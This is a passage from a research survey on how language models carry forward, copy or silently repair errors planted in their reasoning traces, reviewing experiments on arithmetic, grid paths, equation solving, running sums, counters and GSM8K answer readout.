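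On the mathematics problems, correct answers reappeared about 80% of the time and wrong ones about 40%. On the science problems, the figures were 55% and 25%. Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in every combination of model and collection, but the rates varied widely. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrong answers reappeared 62% of the time in one mathematics competition and 22% of the time in science.

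It would be a mistake to read the missing 60% as repairs. The new answer may be wrong in a different way, and the original slip may have come in the quarter that the researchers removed, in which case the model had nothing to repair. The figures show that a wrong trace holds a model less firmly than a correct one. They don't show how often it finds its mistake. (Iwase and colleagues had a practical aim: they give more weight to answers that come back when they combine many attempts at a problem.)

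Models also did worse when a wrong solution was cut off later, leaving more of it in place. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) tested this on 131 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, by having models continue from between 10% and 90% of a wrong solution. A longer piece is more likely to include the mistake and contains more text that builds on it, much like the repeated errors that GPT-4 had trouble repairing.

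Showing a model where the error is doesn't ensure a correct answer either. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of cases after the researchers showed them where the error was. Inserting a statement of low confidence into the trace did turn the models away from wrong paths, and the researchers conclude that the models mainly fail to monitor their own work. The low success rate suggests a second weakness. Showing a model the error should bring d close to 1, so a result below 40% means that r was also low. For the planted errors in GPT-4's traces, r was at least 97%.

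### When only the wrong value is left

The model could still see the question in all of these experiments, but *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) removed it. One problem asks for the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. During the conversation, a false note lists the subtotal for the pens as $27, and the model arrives at $55. A new conversation then begins with only a short memory note from the first. The user says the subtotal for the pens is wrong and asks the model to check it, without giving the correct figure.

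Kwon varied what the note contained. Llama 3.1 8B recovered the correct total at these rates:

| Contents of the note | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Wrong total only | 0% |
| Prices and quantities only | 99% |
| Prices, quantities and the wrong total | 95% |
| Prices, quantities, the false subtotal and the wrong total | 61% to 70% |

The zero in the first row is expected, because a model can't compute a sum without the numbers to add. Grok 4.3, a much stronger model, also scored zero there. Padding the note with irrelevant text made no difference, so the result depended on the inputs rather than the note's length.

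The other rows are more informative. They all contain the same prices and quantities, so the model has the same calculation to do each time, and the user has already said which figure is wrong. The small model still did as much as 38 points worse when the false numbers were left in the note. Grok recovered every time with the false numbers in view, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 when the note included the wrong total. At least for a weak model, a wrong value can still affect the answer when the inputs are available and the user has asked for a correction.

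In the original conversation, where nothing had gone missing, Llama became harder to correct the longer it had worked with the false figure. A vague hint that something was wrong led to the right total in 42% of trials after one turn, but only 4% after eight. Naming the pens as the problem worked better, at 79% after one turn and 50% after eight. Each condition had only 24 trials, but these drops are too large to be just noise.

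Kwon also examined what models do when they can't recover. When the note was empty, Llama and Grok always declined to answer. When it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong number in 17% of cases and Grok did in 57%, always the old total. GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models still declined when allowed to.

The models' caution depended on the format of the answer. When Kwon required them to fill in a number, as software that calls a model often does, GPT-5.4 returned the old wrong total in 72% of cases, Opus in 85% and Sonnet in all of them. With an empty note and the same required field, no model produced that number, so the matches can't be coincidence. This is another reason to be wary of experiments that force an answer straight after a planted error.

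These results concern corrections that a user asked for, which are easier than unprompted ones because a model that gets no hint has to find the problem as well as fix it.

### Does repair become rarer as recomputation gets harder?

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* is the broadest test of this, applying the same procedure to easy and hard tasks. It planted errors only in traces that had originally ended in the right answer. Without planted errors, Gemma 2 9B solved 87% of GSM8K problems, and planted errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, accuracy was 75%, and planted errors led to a wrong answer in 22.3% of continuations. On BIG-Bench Hard, the corresponding figures were 58% and 40.9%.

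This ordering fits the hypothesis, but the type of edit also differed between collections. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and operators. On the other two collections they changed the argument in words, for instance by confidently asserting a wrong answer. They later tested two of the missing combinations. Verbal edits on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%. When numbers were changed in both collections, the rate of wrong answers was therefore about 16 times as high on the harder arithmetic problems as on GSM8K.

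There was a similar spread within MMLU, where every question has four options and the researchers used the same verbal edits throughout. Wrong answers followed 7.5% of the edits in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. Models don't calculate facts of this kind, but as with arithmetic, they can only restore what they can produce themselves.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. The 3.9% figure seems too low for a model of this size, since Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points on GSM8K problems in *Fragile Thoughts*. One likely cause is the choice of edits. Changing "3 + 6 = 9" to "3 - 6 = 9" introduces an error but leaves the correct result, 9, for the next step to use. *Fragile Thoughts* always changed the result. If many of the edits behind the 3.9% figure left the correct result in place, that figure understates how much planted errors affect answers on easy problems.

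The type of edit also mattered more than the researchers' overall analysis suggests. On multistep arithmetic, changed numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, compared with at most about a quarter for verbal edits. Yet the researchers attribute 98.8% of the variation their statistical model explains to task difficulty and 0.8% to the type of edit.

Older results on problems with more steps differ by model. GSM8K problems tend to need more steps than those in Yee and colleagues' other three collections. Llama 3 70B repaired fewer of the small errors on GSM8K, 32% compared with 46% to 62% elsewhere, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus repaired slightly more there than on any of the others. Presumably each step was still easy for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, however many there were, and only Llama was near its limit.

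When models made the mistakes themselves, there is no clear pattern linking a problem's difficulty to whether the mistake persists. Iwase and colleagues measured difficulty by how often a model solves a problem, and compared mathematics and science separately in three of their models. In all six comparisons, models returned to correct answers more reliably on easier problems. In four, they returned to wrong answers about as often on hard problems as on easy ones, and the other two showed small trends in opposite directions. If difficulty made models more likely to keep their mistakes, they should have returned to wrong answers more often on hard problems. This test is indirect, however, because it counts a new wrong answer the same way as a repair.

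All of these studies measure the difficulty of a whole problem, but the hypothesis is about the difficulty of a single value. A problem can be hard because it has many easy steps, and an error planted in one of those steps is easy to repair. This is probably why GPT-4, in Gao's test, recovered almost as often on problems it couldn't solve without a trace as on problems it could.

A direct test would use the second baseline described earlier, in which the model must produce the result of one step immediately from its inputs. The experimenter could sort steps by how reliably the model does this, say "23 - 20", "23 × 47" and "8493 × 7", and plant an error of the same relative size in each. The numbers of written copies and remaining steps would have to stay the same, because repeating an error or planting it late has its own effect. If recovery depends on how hard the step is to recompute, it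 should fall as the model's success on the isolated step falls. If recovery varies even among steps that the model always gets right, something other than difficulty determines whether the model uses the written number.

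## Do models carry a written running value forward through a long calculation?

The apples problem has only two steps, so the model needs the written 3 just once. In a long calculation, each result feeds the next. If a model copies these results from its text, one wrong value should change every value after it. Recomputing a late value takes more work in a longer calculation, because that value depends on all the earlier ones. If models repair fewer errors when repair takes more work, they should carry errors forward most often in long calculations.

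### Long multiplication and paths through a grid

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two tasks whose traces consist almost entirely of intermediate values. The altered carry in the first section came from one of them, long multiplication by the usual school method. To multiply 8493 by 7, the model works from right to left and writes a digit of the result and a carry for each step:

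| Product | With the carry from the line above | Digit | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 = 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 × 7 = 63 | 65 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 × 7 = 28 | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 × 7 = 56 | 59 | 9 | 5 |

The last carry, followed by the digits from bottom to top, gives 59451. If the second number has several digits, the model does this for each digit and then adds the partial products two at a time.

In the traces, the second line is just "9*7=63, digit 5, carry 6", so the model has to add the 2 from the line above without writing the sum. When the researchers changed that 2 to a 4, the sum became 67 and the digit became 7, which is how the model arrived at 59471.

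The other task is to find a path through a grid of numbers from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down, so that the numbers along the path have the largest possible sum. Instead of trying every path, the model fills in a second table with the best sum for each cell:

best(i, j) = max(best(i−1, j), best(i, j−1)) + number(i, j)

One of the grids begins with the rows "15 5 59" and "41 61 7". The best sums for these cells are "15 20 79" and "56 117 124". To get the 117, the model adds the cell's own 61 to the larger of the 20 above it and the 56 to its left. If an experimenter changes the 56 to 58, a model that uses its table will write 119. The final answer is the last entry in the table.

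Both tasks suit the question because the model can't solve large instances of them without a trace. When Zhu and colleagues trained it to answer directly, it had trouble with products of two three-digit numbers and failed completely on longer ones. With a trace, it was nearly perfect.

For the edits, they used four-digit numbers and four-by-four grids. They changed one value per trace, keeping the same number of digits and, in values of more than one digit, the same first digit, so that the new value wouldn't look out of place. They used a simulation to work out what should follow from the changed value, and counted an edit as successful when the model's output matched it. In multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 edits (74%) succeeded. The rate was higher on the grids.

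These rates slightly overstate copying. Some of the multiplication edits changed the total in the last line of the trace, which the model only had to repeat. On a grid, an edit can also leave the correct final answer unchanged. In the example above, the first row of best sums ends in 163. Changing it to 168 raises the sum in the cell below, but the best path to the cell after that comes from the left, so the answer is still 498. Scoring by the final answer would count this edit as a success whether or not the model used the 168.

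Most of the 2,616 failures in multiplication, however, aren't recoveries. In 767 cases the model added up the partial products incorrectly, and in 496 it wrote a partial product that didn't fit its own digits. The largest group, 1,291 cases, is what Zhu and colleagues call shortcuts.

Shortcuts usually occur when one factor is 0 or 1. In the multiplication by 1 from the first section, the digit after the altered carry did change, so the model had read the planted value. It then apparently copied the other factor instead of putting the stored digits together. In training, the digits and the shortcut always led to the same number, so training never rewarded using the digits over the shortcut. The stored digits are just as unnecessary when multiplying by 0.

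So the model carried the value forward except where an easier source was available. Without the shortcut cases, the success rate would be 85%.

The model depends mainly on the numbers in the trace. Zhu and colleagues also trained it on multiplication traces without words such as "digit" and "carry", and it did at least as well. Even when they replaced the written digits and carry of each step with a single vector, accuracy on multiplication stayed almost the same. These results come from one small model trained on tens of thousands of traces in which every line followed from the lines above. A model with broader training may depend less strictly on the text it has written.

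### Traces that belong to a different problem

Training can also produce the opposite behavior. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models to write a trace for the wrong problem and then give the right answer.

They used iGSM, a collection of word problems that a program generates and can check step by step. One problem asks how many organs a salt marsh has, given facts about its manatees and their glands. The trace gives each quantity a letter and works it out from earlier ones, as in "m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16". The sum is 16 rather than 39 because each result is the remainder after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

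For the swapped condition, the researchers paired each training problem with the trace of an unrelated one but kept the correct answer. The trained model likewise wrote neat solutions about other quantities. None of them was valid for the given problem, but the model still gave the right answer in 82% of cases. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the proper traces and another on answers alone. The table shows the share of correct answers by the number of operations a problem needs. None of the models saw problems with more than 15 operations in training.

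| Operations | Proper traces | Swapped traces | No trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 89.2% | 96.9% |
| 8 | 100.0% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 36.6% | 58.2% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |
| Up to 15, mixed | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |

The swapped trace contains nothing the model could use, so the model must have worked out its answers from the question without writing the steps. It did slightly worse than the model that wrote no trace. The 82% is high mainly because nearly half of the problems in the mixed test need four operations or fewer. With 15 operations, the model got 20% right, not much better than the roughly 15% it would get by always answering 0.

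The result shows that a correct answer after a tidy trace is no evidence that the model used the trace, but it doesn't show that models trained on proper traces ignore theirs. At 15 operations, the model with proper traces was right almost every time and the model without a trace only a quarter of the time, so the written steps evidently helped. Swapping the traces also deliberately made them useless, so a model that learned to take values from them would have done worse in training, just as Zhu and colleagues' model would have done worse by ignoring its carries.

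A trace can also be useful without being valid. In another condition, the researchers scrambled the words of roughly the first third of the sentences in every training trace. The model learned to begin its own traces with similarly scrambled sentences, so none of them passed the checker. It still solved 75% of the problems with 15 operations. The scrambled sentences still contained the names and values, and the later sentences were intact.

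The model with proper traces also made mistakes of its own on problems longer than any in its training. At 23 operations it gave 2,376 correct answers, and 750 of them came with an invalid trace. These look like silent recoveries, but most of the ones that the checking program could explain have another cause. In 377 cases, a step used the wrong quantity as its input, and the answer survived for one of these reasons:

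- The wrong quantity happened to lead to the same value (234 cases).
- The model later multiplied the wrong value by zero (119 cases).
- The wrong value reached the answer, which matched anyway (20 cases).
- No later step used the wrong value (4 cases).

In a silent recovery, a later equation would fit the true value but not the written one, and the program should flag it as an arithmetic error. The program found no arithmetic errors in this group of 750, but it couldn't parse 352 of the traces, so it may have missed some recoveries. In the rest, the model appears to have continued from what it had written and reached the right answer by chance. This is common when working with remainders, because there are only 23 possible values and products are often zero.

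### Scoring each written value twice

In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) scored each value against two standards, because comparing it only with the correct value can't distinguish a new mistake from an earlier one carried forward.

Nadgir and colleagues trained the chat version of Zhu and colleagues' model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. The trace contains an operation ("subtract 10 from both sides") followed by the current equation, −4(2x + 13) = −132. This equation is the running value, which Nadgir and colleagues call a state. They trained one version of the model to write the state after every operation, others to write it after every second, third and so on up to every seventh operation, and one to never write it.

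Suppose the model has reached 2x + 13 = 35, although the right side should be 33, and now subtracts 13. What it writes next tells us where it got the value from:

| Next state | Follows from the previous state | Follows from the original equation | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 22 | yes | no | drift |
| 2x = 20 | no | yes | recovery |

After making a mistake, the model can drift, carrying the mistake into later steps (propagation), or recover, returning to the correct value without acknowledging the mistake (silent recovery). The version that wrote the state after every operation tended to drift. Versions with longer intervals between written states were more likely to recover.

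Nadgir and colleagues also took a correct trace up to some point and replaced the next state with one from a different problem that needed the same number of operations. The versions that frequently wrote states tended to solve the new equation, although the original was still at the top. Versions that rarely wrote states were less likely to do so.

The versions that recovered most often also benefited least from their traces, so their recoveries don't show that they checked their work more carefully. The model solved 97% of the problems when it wrote a state after every operation but only 59% when it wrote no states, hardly more than the 56% solved by a model that answered without any trace. When states are seven operations apart, the last one doesn't help much in finding the next, and the model may have been guessing from the whole problem. Nadgir and colleagues describe this as pattern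 recognition in place of step-by-step reasoning.

Relying on the last state can lower accuracy. In another test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but a model that works from the current equation has to undo the added step. When they did this at 20% of the steps, the version that wrote every state solved 333 of 1,000 problems, compared with 473 for the version that wrote none.

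These models are small and specially trained, but there are signs that larger general models also work mostly from recent text. Nadgir and colleagues restricted attention in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, two open models that reason at length, to the question and the most recent part of the trace. On GSM8K, the 14B model kept 75% of its usual accuracy when it could attend to only the last 70 tokens of the trace, and the 32B model did so with the last 40. Correct traces were at least about a thousand tokens long. When the 14B model could attend to 70 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it solved none of the problems.

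A model with such a narrow view can't look up a value from far back, so it must find what it needs in the question or in the last few lines. However, the hidden states of those lines may hold information from earlier text that was visible when the model wrote them. The model could also have redone some steps from the question, which was fully visible.

### Keeping a running sum

In a long calculation, even small error rates matter. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, its chance of making no errors drops to one half after 69 steps.

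Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured this with a task that needs no planning. The model first receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to the running sum and replies with only the new sum. All but the smallest models they tested got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best of these, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If accuracy were the same on every turn, that would mean about 95% accuracy per turn.

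The model stayed nearly perfect over many turns when it only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers. Errors built up when it also had to keep a running sum.

A model that replies without writing any steps almost has to carry the last written sum forward. Sinha and colleagues tested how many words a model can add up in a single reply of this kind. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six. By turn 100, there are far too many entries for a model to add up again from the beginning, so at most it could go back a few entries and continue from the sum written there.

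There are then two different ways in which an early mistake can do damage. The model may add correctly to a wrong sum, so that every later sum is off by the same amount. Or the mistake may make it more likely to add incorrectly later on. In this invented example, the words are worth 5, 7, −4, 2 and 6, and the first mistake comes in turn 2:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
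| Correct sums | 5 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Carries the error forward | 5 | 15 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Makes new errors as well | 5 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 21 |
| Recovers silently | 5 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

In the second row, four of the five sums are wrong, but the model made only one mistake. In the third row it made three. Sinha and colleagues distinguish these cases with turn accuracy, which counts a sum as correct if it follows from the model's previous sum, just as an equation can be checked against the previous state. A carried error then counts only once, and any further drop in turn accuracy means that something else is going wrong. However, turn accuracy also counts a silent recovery as a mistake, because the 8 in the last row doesn't follow from the 15.

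Turn accuracy fell as the conversations got longer. Length alone could explain this, so the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, varying the share of wrong sums. They always measured turn accuracy at turn 100, so the length stayed the same and only the number of past errors differed.

Both factors mattered. Even with a flawless history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suspect it occurs because language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a conversation full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a likely continuation.

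Larger models handled long calculations better, but not past errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy dropped steadily as the share of errors in it rose. A few of the answers counted as wrong may be silent recoveries, for instance when a model skipped a wrong entry and continued from the correct one before it. The paper doesn't separate these from real mistakes.

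Limiting the history gave further evidence that old errors do harm beyond making the current sum wrong. When the researchers gave Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. Those turns still included the last sum, right or wrong, so the limit couldn't remove an error already in that sum and could only reduce the influence of older mistakes.

Asking the models to check the previous sum before each reply was less successful. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but their accuracy collapsed once the checks filled the available context. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on performed about the same, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

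Thinking had already removed the effect in these Qwen3 models, so the instruction was unnecessary. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many of the earlier sums were wrong, even when all of them were. In thinking mode, the model writes a trace before each reply, and the conversation keeps the replies from earlier turns but not the traces.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models toward correct results and not just likely continuations, or the models may have less earlier work to imitate because their old traces are missing. Ordinary step-by-step prompting didn't protect Gemma 3 models, but they hadn't had the same training, and their old traces also stayed in the context, including the errors the researchers had written into them.

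It isn't clear whether the thinking models reused the running sum or recomputed it. Sinha and colleagues report that the models' traces didn't refer to earlier replies, which suggests that they added up all the words again. A model can do this if it has room to write. GPT-5 with thinking, for example, could add up more than 2,000 words in a single reply. But a model that recomputed the true sum after a wrong entry would lose points under turn accuracy, and these models didn't, so perhaps they reused the last sum without mentioning it. Planting one wrong sum would settle this, because the error would carry over into the next number only if the model reused that sum.

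### A counter that is ten too high

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, ran this kind of test on an even simpler running value, a counter. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a long series of records and wrote a line for each, beginning with the counter, which had to go up by 1 every time. Without interference, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

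At the first suitable record from step 100 on, Serval changed the counter in the model's own line to the true value plus 10. For example, a line that should have begun with 101 began with 111. The model then continued to step 200. Serval checked the counter between 16 and 20 steps after the change, in 20 runs with different records.

In all 20, the counter was still exactly 10 too high. The model had carried the error forward, counting correctly from the wrong number. Every counter in the steps that Serval checked was wrong, but by the standard of turn accuracy the model made no further mistakes there, and it showed no sign of having become less reliable at counting.

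Two differences explain the contrast with the running sum. Adding 1 is much simpler than looking up a number and adding it, so there is less room for new mistakes. Serval also planted only one error, after which the lines again followed a perfectly regular pattern, while Sinha and colleagues found the drop in accuracy when they varied the share of errors across the whole history.

In a second set of 20 runs, Serval put a short reminder of the last correct counter in front of every message after the change. The counter returned to the true value in all 20 runs, usually at the next step and always within two, so the wrong number in the history didn't prevent the model from using a better one. Without the reminder, the model would have had to count more than a hundred messages in one go, and its instructions were to keep the counter going. These runs show that the model depends on the written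 value when it has no practical alternative, but not whether it would still use that value if recomputing were easy.

They also don't show whether the model reads the last counter and adds 1 or continues a familiar pattern of rising numbers, because both would give the same result.

A further experiment tested how often the model needs the reminder. Serval first disturbed the counting by inserting a block of irrelevant text before every message, which led to errors in 15 of 20 runs. Adding a reminder before every message eliminated the errors. With neutral text of the same length instead of the reminder, there were errors in 19 runs, so the reminder didn't work merely by separating the irrelevant text from the record.

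When Serval gave the reminder only once, right after the first error, four of the 15 runs that had an error returned to the correct counter and kept it until the end. Four others returned but went wrong again later, one was correct only briefly, and one had its first error too close to the end to judge. The irrelevant text continued throughout, so the later errors may have been new ones. In the remaining five runs, the model continued from its own wrong number even though the correct one was directly before the next record.

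## Do models copy a wrong number even when they could work out the right one?

A model that is a hundred steps into a calculation practically has to continue from the last value it wrote, but it could recompute a value that is only one easy addition away. Suppose the apples trace reads "23 - 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 7" and the model must now give its final answer. It can repeat the incorrect 7 or add 3 and 6 again.

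Ming Liu ran this kind of test in *The Readout Shortcut*, using the first 500 problems in the GSM8K test set and the chat versions of three small open models: Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B. When the models wrote their own traces, Qwen solved 67% of the problems, Gemma 66% and Llama 46%.

For each model, Liu kept the problems it had solved and prefilled its response with a finished trace, followed by the marker GSM8K uses before the final answer. Liu then recorded the next number the model wrote, so the test covers only the answer readout.

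### How much the written answer contributes

Liu first compared three versions of each trace. To make a number wrong, a program moved it up or down by about 30%, and by at least 1. The table shows how the versions could look for the apples example, along with the share of correct answers.

| Version | Apples trace | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every number wrong | 29 - 14 = 4, 4 + 5 = 7 | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
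| B: only the answer right | 29 - 14 = 4, 4 + 5 = 9 | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| C: everything right | 23 - 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 9 | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

The difference B − A is the gain from leaving the correct answer in the trace. It was 92 points for Qwen, 87 for Llama and 54 for Gemma. The difference C − B is the further gain from correct intermediate steps. It was zero for Qwen, less than one point for Llama and 2.4 points for Gemma. (Gemma did badly even with a perfect trace because the format of the prefill clashed with its chat format.)

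Qwen and Llama already scored at or near 100% in version B, so C − B could not have been much larger. Liu therefore repeated the comparison with the base version of Qwen, from before chat training, which scored 73.5% in version B. Correct steps raised this to only 75.5%, a difference that could be chance. Once the answer was in the trace, the steps before it made almost no difference to these models' scores.

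### Right steps, wrong last number

The next tests kept the intermediate steps correct and changed only the ending. In one, Liu replaced every copy of the correct answer with the same wrong number. In another, Liu cut the trace off before the sentence where the correct answer first appeared, leaving about 80% of the text.

| What comes before the forced answer | Apples version | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
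|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | (question only) | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Right steps, wrong last number | 23 - 20 = 3, 3 + 6 = 7 | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Right steps, last number removed | 23 - 20 = 3 | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence | 23 - 20 = 3. The answer is determined by the steps above. | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

With no trace, Qwen got 10.6% right, so it could rarely solve a whole problem in one go. With sound steps and a wrong last number, it got 7.6% right, about the same as when every number was wrong. In 92% of these cases, it gave that wrong number as its answer. When Liu removed the number, accuracy rose to 39.9%.

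Qwen therefore did much better with the shortened trace, although it contained nothing that the longer one lacked. In the apples example, the longer trace spells out the addition "3 + 6", while a model with the shortened one has to find the 6 in the question. The 32-point difference means that on roughly a third of the problems, Qwen could finish the calculation but gave a wrong answer when there was a wrong number to copy.

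The other two rows rule out simpler explanations. Qwen succeeded far less often without a trace, so it wasn't just solving the problem again from the question. The missing number also mattered more than the abrupt ending. The closing sentence makes the trace look finished without supplying a number, and Qwen and Llama did at least as well with it as without it. Gemma improved by 15 points, so the format also mattered for that model.

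Most of the calculations that Qwen completed were short. Liu counted a problem as one operation from finished if adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two numbers in the last remaining sentence gives the answer. Qwen solved 45% of these problems and 23% of the others, so about 107 of its 123 correct answers were in the first group. The rule is crude and would miss the apples problem, where one addition is left but the 6 is in the question.

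The paper's abstract describes this simple arithmetic as "suppressed" when there is a number to copy. Taken literally, this means the model works out the 9 and copying then overrides it. But the model might also never start the addition, because its attention goes straight to the written 7. Under both explanations, the model writes 7, and may write 9 if the 7 is removed. Liu acknowledges in the body of the paper that the results don't distinguish between the two. Showing active suppression would require finding the 9 in the hidden states while the model writes 7, and then showing that the model writes 9 when copying is blocked. Liu's experiments with attention heads identify components that matter for copying, but they don't settle which explanation is right.

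### Which numbers the models copy

In another set of tests, Liu kept the whole correct trace and added a wrong number after it. In one problem, the correct answer was 72, but Qwen answered 45 when Liu added "Therefore, the answer is 45." When the trace stopped before its final step, with nothing added, Qwen answered 72.

Qwen and Llama both copied the added number in 95% of cases when it was off by 1, and in 87% to 88% when it was a random number with the same number of digits. Adding a sentence without a number also lowered Qwen's accuracy, by 22 points, but that effect can't explain why nearly all of the answers matched the added number.

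The size of the error mattered much less here than in Yee and colleagues' experiments, where larger models repaired large errors far more often than small errors. Liu's random numbers were less absurd than a shift of 101 in a small sum, but many must still have been far off. At the readout, these small models seem to do little to check whether a number is plausible.

The wording around the number mattered more. X stands for the wrong number in each of these additions:

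| Added text | Qwen copied X | Llama copied X |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is X" or similar | 89% | 88% |
| "But wait, actually it should be X" | 77% | 85% |
| X alone | 45% | 26% |
| "Note: X" | 21% | 34% |

So the text has to present the last number as the answer for the models to copy it, though it doesn't need a standard phrase to do so. Both models still copied the wrong number at least 90% of the time with three invented markers in place of the usual one before the forced answer.

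The position of the step containing the answer mattered even when that answer was correct. Liu moved this step to different places in the trace and shuffled the other steps. Qwen gave the right answer 61% of the time when the step came first, 69% when it came three quarters of the way through and 99% when it came last. Llama did so 67%, 77% and 96% of the time.

When the added number was a subtotal from earlier in the same trace, Qwen copied it in 86% of cases, but Llama did so in only 25% and usually gave the correct answer instead. Llama may have copied the number less often because the trace had already used it for something else.

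Gemma copied an added wrong number less often, only 12% to 19% of the time on the 196 problems where the format caused no difficulty. But these traces still contained the correct answer, which Gemma could have copied instead. When Liu replaced every correct copy, Gemma wrote the wrong number in 57% of cases and the right one in only 1%. Gemma was more selective about which number it copied, but there is little sign that it recomputed anything.

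### Larger models

The same caution applies to the two larger models in the study. Qwen2.5-7B copied an added wrong number in about 10% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 5% to 32%, depending on the kind of number. Leaving the correct answer in the trace was still worth 94 points for Qwen and 80 for Llama, so both models depended heavily on it. But they were much better at ignoring a false answer next to it. Liu didn't test models of this size on traces where the steps were correct and only the final number was wrong, so we don't know whether they would have recomputed the answer.

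Llama-3.1-8B was the only model whose answers depended much on the steps as well as the last number in the trace. With the correct answer in place, wrong steps lowered its accuracy from 100% to 80%. Liu suggests that this larger model can partly recover the answer from the steps. It may also have followed the wrong steps to a wrong answer.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to reason by learning from a larger reasoning model, still copied an added wrong number in 71% of cases. The ordinary Qwen and Llama models of similar size did so more often, but leaving the correct answer in the trace raised the distilled model's score by just as much as theirs, 93 points.

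A much larger model was very hard to mislead in a related test. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, gave GPT-OSS-120B its own traces for problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and forced it to answer. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% even when they inserted "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Masking every occurrence of the true answer lowered accuracy to 73.3%, still far above the 4% the model reached without a trace.

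The second result shows that GPT-OSS-120B can often complete a trace when the answer is masked. This may take very little work. For example, one trace ends with 21 + 49 = 70, so when the 70 is masked, the model only has to do one addition.

The first result is weaker evidence than it looks. The true answer was still in the trace, and the false one was 123 for every problem, so the model could have answered correctly by choosing the better of the two written numbers. Chen and colleagues didn't test what happens when the steps are right and the only written answer is wrong. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* offers some evidence from other models. It reports that reasoning models, especially larger ones, can answer correctly after a corrupted trace even with the question removed.

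### Repeating the answer is what a readout should do

Liu also checked whether the models copy when nobody interferes with their traces. Across 500 problems, the final answer matched the last number in the model's own trace 96% to 97% of the time. Even among wrong answers, 91% to 96% matched. The models were almost always right when the last number in the trace was the correct answer, but at most 3% of the time when it wasn't.

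Liu's finding that wrong answers match the last number in the trace is consistent with that number reflecting the model's calculation. A model that calculates every step from the one before and makes a mistake along the way will write a wrong result at the end and then repeat it as its answer. Liu argues that if the last number reflected the calculation, wrong answers would match other numbers in the trace more often, but in this example they match the last one.

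The study's main limit is that a high rate of copying at the final readout reveals little about how the model produced the earlier steps. In an ordinary trace, the last number is already the result of those steps, so a good readout repeats it. Working it out again would be unnecessary and could introduce new errors. The earlier steps clearly matter, since Qwen solved only 10.6% of problems without a trace that it had solved with one.

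Liu explicitly makes no claim about calculation while a model is writing a trace, but warns that we can learn little about the answers of such small models by checking individual steps. That warning applies to edited traces, in which the steps and the last number disagree. When the model writes the whole trace, the last number may well come from the steps, and if it does, an error in them is a good reason to doubt the answer.

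Forcing the model to answer at once is another limit. Chen and colleagues found that, without a trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the AIME problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer at once. With a complete trace, its accuracy was almost the same either way.

It is also unclear who wrote the traces in Liu's main tests, since one appendix describes them as written by people and another implies that the models wrote them. When Liu shuffled the steps of traces that Qwen and Llama had definitely written themselves, accuracy fell about as much as in the main tests, so the source of the text may not matter much here.

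### Why a model can add correctly and still miss the error

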